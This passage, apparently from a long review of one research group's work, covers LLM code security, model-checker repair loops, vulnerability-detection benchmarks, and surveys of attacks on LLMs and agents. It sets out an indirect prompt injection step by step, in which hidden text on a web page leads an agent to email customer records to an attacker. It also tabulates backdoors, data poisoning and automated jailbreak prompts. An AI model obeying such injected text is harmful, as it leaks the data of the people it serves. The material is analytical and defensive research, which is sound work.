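| GPT-4o-mini | 57.14% | 4.23% | 36.77% |
| Llama2-13B | 51.30% | 12.36% | 31.78% |
| All nine models | 62.07% | 8.27% | 26.99% |

The remaining programs caused errors in the checker. The ranking of the models is unreliable because it depends heavily on how many programs ESBMC left undecided. GPT-4o-mini has the third-lowest share of flawed programs overall, but the highest of the nine models, 93%, among programs with a definite result.

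The two most common flaws were using a null pointer, which refers to no valid memory, and reading user input without limiting its length. Many such flaws would crash a program without helping an attacker. ESBMC can't detect some other serious weaknesses, such as SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The figures cover only AI-written code, so they don't show that people write safer C.

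The nine models are now old, but LLMs still produce vulnerable code. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven popular LLMs and found vulnerabilities in code from all of them, most of critical or high severity.

### Sending the counterexample back

A counterexample tells a programmer what went wrong, and it can tell an LLM the same. Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, built a repair tool, ESBMC-AI, on this idea:

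1. ESBMC checks a program.
2. If it finds a flaw, the tool sends the LLM the code and the counterexample, including the line and the type of flaw.
3. The LLM rewrites the code.
4. ESBMC checks the new version, and the cycle repeats if it fails.

In one of their examples, a program sets *x* to 77, *y* to *x*³ and *z* to *y*². The result, 208,422,380,089, is far above 2,147,483,647, the largest number an ordinary C integer can usually hold. GPT-3.5 detected no problem with the code and miscalculated the result as 208,598,234,889, which Tihanyi and colleagues accepted as correct. After receiving ESBMC's report, GPT-3.5 switched to a larger integer type, and the program passed.

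The main results come from a 2024 revision that used GPT-4o. The tool repaired 90.40% of overflows from unchecked input, 86.47% of divisions by zero, 70.27% of overflows in addition and 69.66% of array overruns. Tihanyi and colleagues presented the work at the software testing conference AST in April 2025.

A repair that passes is only as reliable as the check. To keep the tool fast, the team again limited ESBMC to one pass through each loop and ten seconds per program, and set it not to report unfinished loops. With those settings, the array loop above would pass without any repair. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the checker's development, accordingly describes the guarantees for accepted repairs as "bounded". To partly make up for this, the team had experts inspect 1,337 samples by hand. The experts also looked for repairs that changed what the program was supposed to do, which ESBMC would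 not detect.

### SecureFalcon: a faster guess

A complete check can take a long time, even for a short program. ESBMC took more than seven hours on eleven lines of code with one loop inside another. In *SecureFalcon*, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023) instead trained an LLM to recognise flawed code. They based it on Falcon-40B, one of TII's own language models, but cut it from 40 billion parameters to 121 million. It classifies a typical piece of code in about 0.6 seconds, fast enough to warn programmers as they work. Unlike ESBMC, it can also handle fragments that don't compile.

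On FormAI, SecureFalcon told flawed programs from clean ones with 94% accuracy. Labelling every program flawed would have scored 77%. A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored 91%. Ferrag and colleagues acknowledged that the patterns in FormAI might be simple enough for traditional methods to find.

The sizes of the training and test sets also suggest that the two overlapped. FormAI has 57,389 distinct flawed programs, but the team's prepared data had 70,907 flawed samples, 55,374 for training and 15,533 for testing. This would happen if the team listed a program once for each of its flaws, split the list at random, and removed duplicates only within each part. At least 13,518 of the flawed test programs would then also have been in the training data, and the model could have memorized them. This assumes the samples are whole FormAI programs, which fit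 the average sample length of 272 words better than single functions do.

The second test used FalconVulnDB, which the team assembled from six public datasets, mostly of code from real projects. SecureFalcon had to name the type of flaw, and it was 92% accurate. Labelling every sample clean would have been 81% accurate. Its macro-F1 was only 0.74, because the model was nearly perfect on some types of flaw and poor on others. For out-of-bounds writes, the general category that includes the array loop above, its F1 was 0.26.

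The paper's title became more cautious between versions. The July 2023 preprint had the subtitle "The Next Cyber Reasoning System for Cyber Security". The version published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2025 had the subtitle "Are We There Yet in Automated Software Vulnerability Detection With LLMs?" Ferrag and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect LLMs to match a model checker at that stage, and recommended using the two together.

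### Testing other people's models

The group also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or data that researchers use to compare systems. *CyberMetric* (2024), by Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, tests knowledge of cybersecurity with multiple-choice questions, in sets of 80, 500, 2,000 and 10,000. GPT-3.5 generated the questions from standards, books and research papers, and experts spent more than 200 hours checking them.

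The team tested 25 LLMs and gave the 80-question set to thirty people. The best models beat the people. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such benchmarks, names GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, Falcon-180B-Chat and Gemini Pro 1.0 among these models. Highly experienced experts still beat small models such as Phi-2. Because the people were not allowed to look anything up, the comparison mainly tests memory, where an LLM has an obvious advantage.

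*CASTLE* (2025), which Ferrag wrote with Richard Dubniczky, Tihanyi, Cordeiro and others, tests whether tools can find flaws in code. It has 250 short handwritten programs covering 25 common types of weakness. The team compared ten LLMs with two formal verification tools and thirteen static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code. The static analysers raised many false alarms. The LLMs did very well on the short programs, but became less accurate and reported more flaws that did not exist as the code grew longer.

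Both sets of results describe the models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

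## Surveys of generative AI and the security of AI agents

In Abu Dhabi, Ferrag mostly used LLMs for defense, to look for attacks or for flaws in code. In May 2024 he and five colleagues at TII posted a survey that also covered attacks on the LLMs themselves. A second survey, in 2025, focused on LLM agents, which are LLMs connected to tools and memory so they can carry out multi-step tasks. He later tested such agents at UAEU, mainly in simulated drone missions.

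### The 2024 survey

*Generative AI and Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Ferrag, Alwahedi and colleagues, 2024) reviews research that applies LLMs to security tasks, such as detecting malware and phishing or finding faults in chip designs. It also describes the main models, the datasets for training and testing them, and how attackers can exploit them.

The preprint had the subtitle "All Insights You Need". The journal version, *Generative AI in cybersecurity* (2025), has the subtitle "A comprehensive review of LLM applications and vulnerabilities" and two more authors, Debbah and Tamas Bisztray, who had worked on FormAI-v2. Khalifa University's page for the article lists 136 citations in Scopus.

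A revised preprint also adds studies dated 2025, which cannot have been in the May 2024 text. Its abstract gives the number of models as 42, but its conclusion mentions 35 models described and 40 tested, probably figures from an earlier draft.

The team ran two tests of its own. It gave 42 models questions from CyberMetric, the group's multiple-choice benchmark, and asked 19 models to find bugs in chip designs. The chip test used about 10,000 samples from Chrysalis, a dataset of designs with deliberately inserted bugs. In one prompt, the team asked only whether a design had a bug. In another, it asked for the bug's number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of types of flaw. Llama 3 found the most bugs but was poor at naming their type. Mixtral found fewer but recognised a wider range of types.

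The yes-or-no score was the share of all samples in which the model correctly reported a bug. It didn't penalise false alarms, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have got the highest possible score.

The survey is more useful where it presents conflicting studies together, as it does with studies of programmers who use AI assistants. Sandoval and colleagues found that an assistant made code only slightly less secure. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were overconfident about it. Hamer and colleagues found fewer flaws in LLM-generated code than in snippets from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

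Ferrag and colleagues are less consistent in judging results. They call an intrusion detector for satellite networks "transformative" because it had 100% accuracy on a public dataset. Given what Galal found in Edge-IIoTset, a perfect score is a reason to check the data. They are more careful about software flaws, reporting Ding and colleagues' finding that results on an older dataset, BigVul, greatly exaggerate how well LLMs find vulnerable code, and that the same kinds of model do much worse on cleaner data.

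The descriptions of individual models also need caution, because for many general-purpose models the team lists possible uses such as "threat intelligence" or "malware detection" without citing a test of the model on that task.

There is also a mistake in the background chapter's account of the gated recurrent unit, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, *h*. At each step it combines the old summary with a proposed new one, *h̃*:

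*h<sub>t</sub>* = (1 − *z<sub>t</sub>*) *h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *z<sub>t</sub>* *h̃<sub>t</sub>*,

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is between 0 and 1. The accompanying text explains that a *z<sub>t</sub>* close to 1 keeps most of the old summary. The formula does the opposite. With *z<sub>t</sub>* = 0.9, only 10% of the weight is on the old summary.

### Eight weaknesses and their defences

The survey lists eight ways to attack an LLM or a service built on one.

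| Weakness | What happens | Main defences recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | Limit what the model may do; ask the user before sensitive actions |
| Insecure output handling | Another program runs or displays the model's output without checking it | Validate and encode the output |
| Training data poisoning | An attacker plants false or harmful examples in the training data | Verify sources; filter data; watch for signs of poisoning |
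| Inference data poisoning | Harmful answers appear only in certain conditions, such as a limit on answer length | Audit answers under different settings |
| Adversarial instructions | A harmless-looking request leads a model to write working code with a hidden flaw | Check the code; train the model on such requests |
| Automatic adversarial prompts | A program searches for text that gets past the model's safety training | More resistant training; real-time monitoring |
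| Insecure plugins | An add-on has too much access or accepts unchecked input | Give each add-on only the access it needs |
| Denial of service | Someone sends more requests, or costlier ones, than the service can handle | Limit requests per user; add server capacity |

Several of these categories match a list from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. Three others (inference data poisoning and the two "adversarial" entries) are each based largely on one study, as are many of the attacks in Ferrag's 2016 survey.

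The 2024 survey lists defences beside each weakness but, unlike the 2016 survey, does not grade them. This avoids ratings that nobody has tested, but readers cannot tell which defences work, or how well. The tables of published studies are more helpful because most rows give the dataset, the main result and the remaining problems.

Some evidence in the survey suggests that the defences are weak. The survey reports that prompt injection succeeded at significant rates against the models tested in Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Making a model more cautious can also lead it to refuse harmless requests, and Meta measured the share it refuses as the false refusal rate.

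At least one of the protections that Ferrag and colleagues suggest would not work. They propose storing a model's parameters less precisely, which they believe would make the model harder to reverse-engineer or tamper with. This compression saves memory, but anyone who obtains the smaller file can still run and alter it.

### Agents and prompt injection

A chatbot only produces text, but in an agent, software around the model acts on that text. In *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (June 2025), Ferrag, Tihanyi, Maglaras, Hamouda and Debbah surveyed the attacks that this makes possible. They wrote that the 2024 survey had lacked depth on threats to communication between agents.

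An agent is built around an LLM. Since 2023, models have been able to request a tool, such as a search engine or a database, in a fixed format so that other software can carry out the request. Many agents can also consult a memory or a collection of documents. Shared protocols connect the parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent look up which tools a service offers, agree on a data format and request human approval for sensitive steps. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass work to one another.

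Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and the agent can also read the company's customer database and send email.

1. The agent fetches the page, where an attacker has hidden a passage addressed to AI systems.
2. The passage enters the model's input along with the manager's request. The model receives both as text, and has no dependable way to tell which of them it should obey.
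3. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, it looks up customer records and emails them to the attacker.

This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. As with the wormholes in Ferrag's doctoral work, authentication would not stop the attack, because the page really comes from the supplier's site.

Each extra tool can add risk by letting in an attacker's text, as the browser did, or by giving the attacker a way to do harm, as the email tool did. Other agents add more routes for attack. Ten agents that can all message one another have 45 links between them, and one compromised agent can pass bad instructions to the other nine.

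Ferrag and colleagues sort more than thirty attack techniques into four classes. They also compare success rates from eight studies, three of which appear here.

| Class of threat | Example | Success rate in one study |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Prompt injection that adapts to the defences | At least 50% |
| Model compromise | A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | 100% |
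| System and privacy attacks | False documents planted where the model looks up facts | 90% |
| Protocol vulnerabilities | Abuse of MCP or A2A connections | None in the comparison |

Ferrag and colleagues write that the rates show how vulnerable agents are to "input manipulation and protocol exploits". The rates are better evidence for input manipulation than for protocol exploits, because none of the eight is for an attack on a protocol. The studies also used different models and tasks, and two date from 2023. The rates show that each attack worked in its own experiment, but not how often it would succeed against a company's agent today.

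For MCP, the survey proposes adjusting how far an agent trusts a service as circumstances change, and keeping cryptographic records of where data came from. Such records would help trace an attack and exclude unknown sources. They would not be enough in the example above, where the attacker has altered a known source's page. Limiting the agent's access to customer records, or requiring the manager to approve outgoing email, would address that case more directly.

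Researchers have studied attacks on agents far more than defences. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper. About 56 of the papers dealt with a model's inputs, including prompt injection, while only about four dealt with its actions, such as the misuse of tools.

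Hossain and colleagues also observe that most reviews of agents do not explain how their authors searched for and selected papers. They are describing the field in general, but neither of Ferrag's two surveys has a section on this. If an attack is missing from the surveys, readers cannot tell whether researchers have not studied it or Ferrag's team overlooked it.

### Language models in charge of drones

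At UAEU, Ferrag began working with Abderrahmane Lakas, a colleague in his department. They and Debbah built three benchmarks for LLMs that control drones, or unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), which could crash if the LLM makes a mistake.

The first benchmark, UAVBench, appeared in November 2025. An LLM generated its 50,000 flight scenarios, each with a mission, an aircraft, an environment and a set of risks, and the team checked them for safety in several stages. A companion set has 50,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from aerodynamics to ethics. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) summarizes the results for the 32 models tested, which did well on perception and on following policy but worse when a decision involved ethical limits or scarce resources.

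*α³-Bench*, from January 2026, turns the scenarios into conversations. The LLM controls the drone and discusses the mission with a human operator over several turns, calling tools and contacting other agents as needed. The simulated 6G connection can slow down or lose data. The score has six parts: task completion, compliance with safety policy, consistency of tool use, interaction quality, robustness to poor network conditions, and communication overhead.

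Several of the 17 models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for both task performance and safety. On a degraded network, scores for coping with the connection fell by as much as 30–40%, so a model that flies well with a good signal may be much less dependable when the signal is poor.

The corpus has about 113,000 conversations, but each model was tested on only a small sample of them. The paper describes the sample as 50 conversations "per scenario" in some places and "per model" in another. "Per model" must be right, since 50 for each of UAVBench's 50,000 scenarios would be 2.5 million, far more than the corpus has. Fifty is a small sample for a claim about safety, because a model that completed all 50 missions without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

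The third benchmark adds an attacker. For *α³-SecBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) wrote 20,000 attack scenarios that they could add to the existing missions. These cover 175 types of threat to seven parts of the system, from the sensors to the LLM's own reasoning. The attacks change only what the agent observes. In one possible case, an attacker feeds the drone a false position. A good agent would do three things:

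1. It would notice that the position is implausible and raise an alert. Identifying the underlying weakness by its CWE category earns further credit. This is the *security* part of the score.
2. It would switch to a cautious action such as hovering, returning or landing, which counts as *resilience*.
3. It would use only tools that exist and actions that the rules allow, which counts as *trust*.

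The team tested 23 models, whose overall scores ranged from 12.9% to 57.1%. Many models noticed almost at once that something was wrong, typically averaging a tenth of a turn or less. They were much worse at identifying the weakness, which took some of them up to 198 turns, and their responses were inconsistent. Some models made up to 686 calls to nonexistent tools, and some made up to 70 unsafe calls.

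| Benchmark | Test material | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVBench | 50,000 scenarios and 50,000 questions | 32 | Weak on ethical limits and scarce resources |
| α³-Bench | About 113,000 conversations | 17 | Several models at 0.95 or more on task and safety |
| α³-SecBench | 20,000 attack scenarios | 23 | Overall scores from 12.9% to 57.1% |

The two benchmarks use different scores and different sets of models, so the difference between 95% and 57% doesn't measure how much an attacker reduces a drone's safety. A drone could also land safely and still lose marks because its agent chose the wrong CWE category. The stronger evidence is within *α³-SecBench*, where the same models were better at detecting an attack than at responding to it. An operator who relied on the alerts alone would overestimate how well the agent could handle an attack.

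All three benchmarks use scenarios that an LLM wrote. Automatic checks can confirm that a scenario is complete and physically possible, but not that it resembles real missions or the behavior of real attackers. LLMs may also score higher on scenarios that a similar model wrote. Test flights, or scenarios based on records of real incidents, would show how far the scores apply to actual drones.

### Views on the benefits and dangers of AI

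In the 2024 survey, Ferrag and colleagues call LLMs a "game-changing technology" for cybersecurity. They expect LLMs mainly to relieve overworked defenders, since an LLM can read far more alerts, logs and threat reports than a person and pick out those that matter. They also expect LLMs to help with routine patching, investigations after an attack, and staff training.

The same abilities help attackers. One study in the survey, by Ranade and colleagues, used a language model to write fake threat reports, and professional threat hunters were as likely to believe them as genuine ones. Ferrag and colleagues also warn that AI makes phishing emails more convincing, but their evidence is mixed. They describe a large company whose LLM filter blocked 95% of phishing emails until attackers adapted, without naming the company or citing a source. They also cite a comparison by Heiding and colleagues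 in which phishing emails that people designed using an established method got more clicks than GPT-4's.

On alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, the survey relies on other researchers' work. It cites Liu and colleagues' finding that safety training does not reduce all kinds of harmful output consistently, and work by Zou and colleagues on automated ways to get around such training. On governance, it follows OWASP in advising organisations that build and use LLMs to obtain training data ethically and be open about their data and methods.

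Ferrag's most detailed proposal for controlling agents concerns mobile networks. *6G Needs Agents* (May 2026), by Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, argues that LLM agents should help run 6G networks, which the industry expects to introduce around 2030. An agent would interpret a goal, such as keeping an emergency service connected, and work out the steps. Conventional software, rather than the agent, would check each step against the network's policies and then execute it. The paper calls this "bounded" autonomy.

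A conventional tool checks what the LLM proposes, as in ESBMC-AI, but it can only enforce rules someone has written down. For example, a policy could block a call to a forbidden tool but fail to stop a permitted action taken at the wrong moment.

The team also tested whether current models could do the job on phones, on nearby servers and in the core of the network. No model was fast enough, accurate enough and able to handle enough traffic at the same time, and compression helped some models more than others. Ferrag and colleagues therefore recommend using different models in different parts of the network. Even then, conventional software would have to handle the fastest decisions, because research targets for 6G include delays of 0.1 to 1 millisecond, too short for an LLM to reason through several steps.
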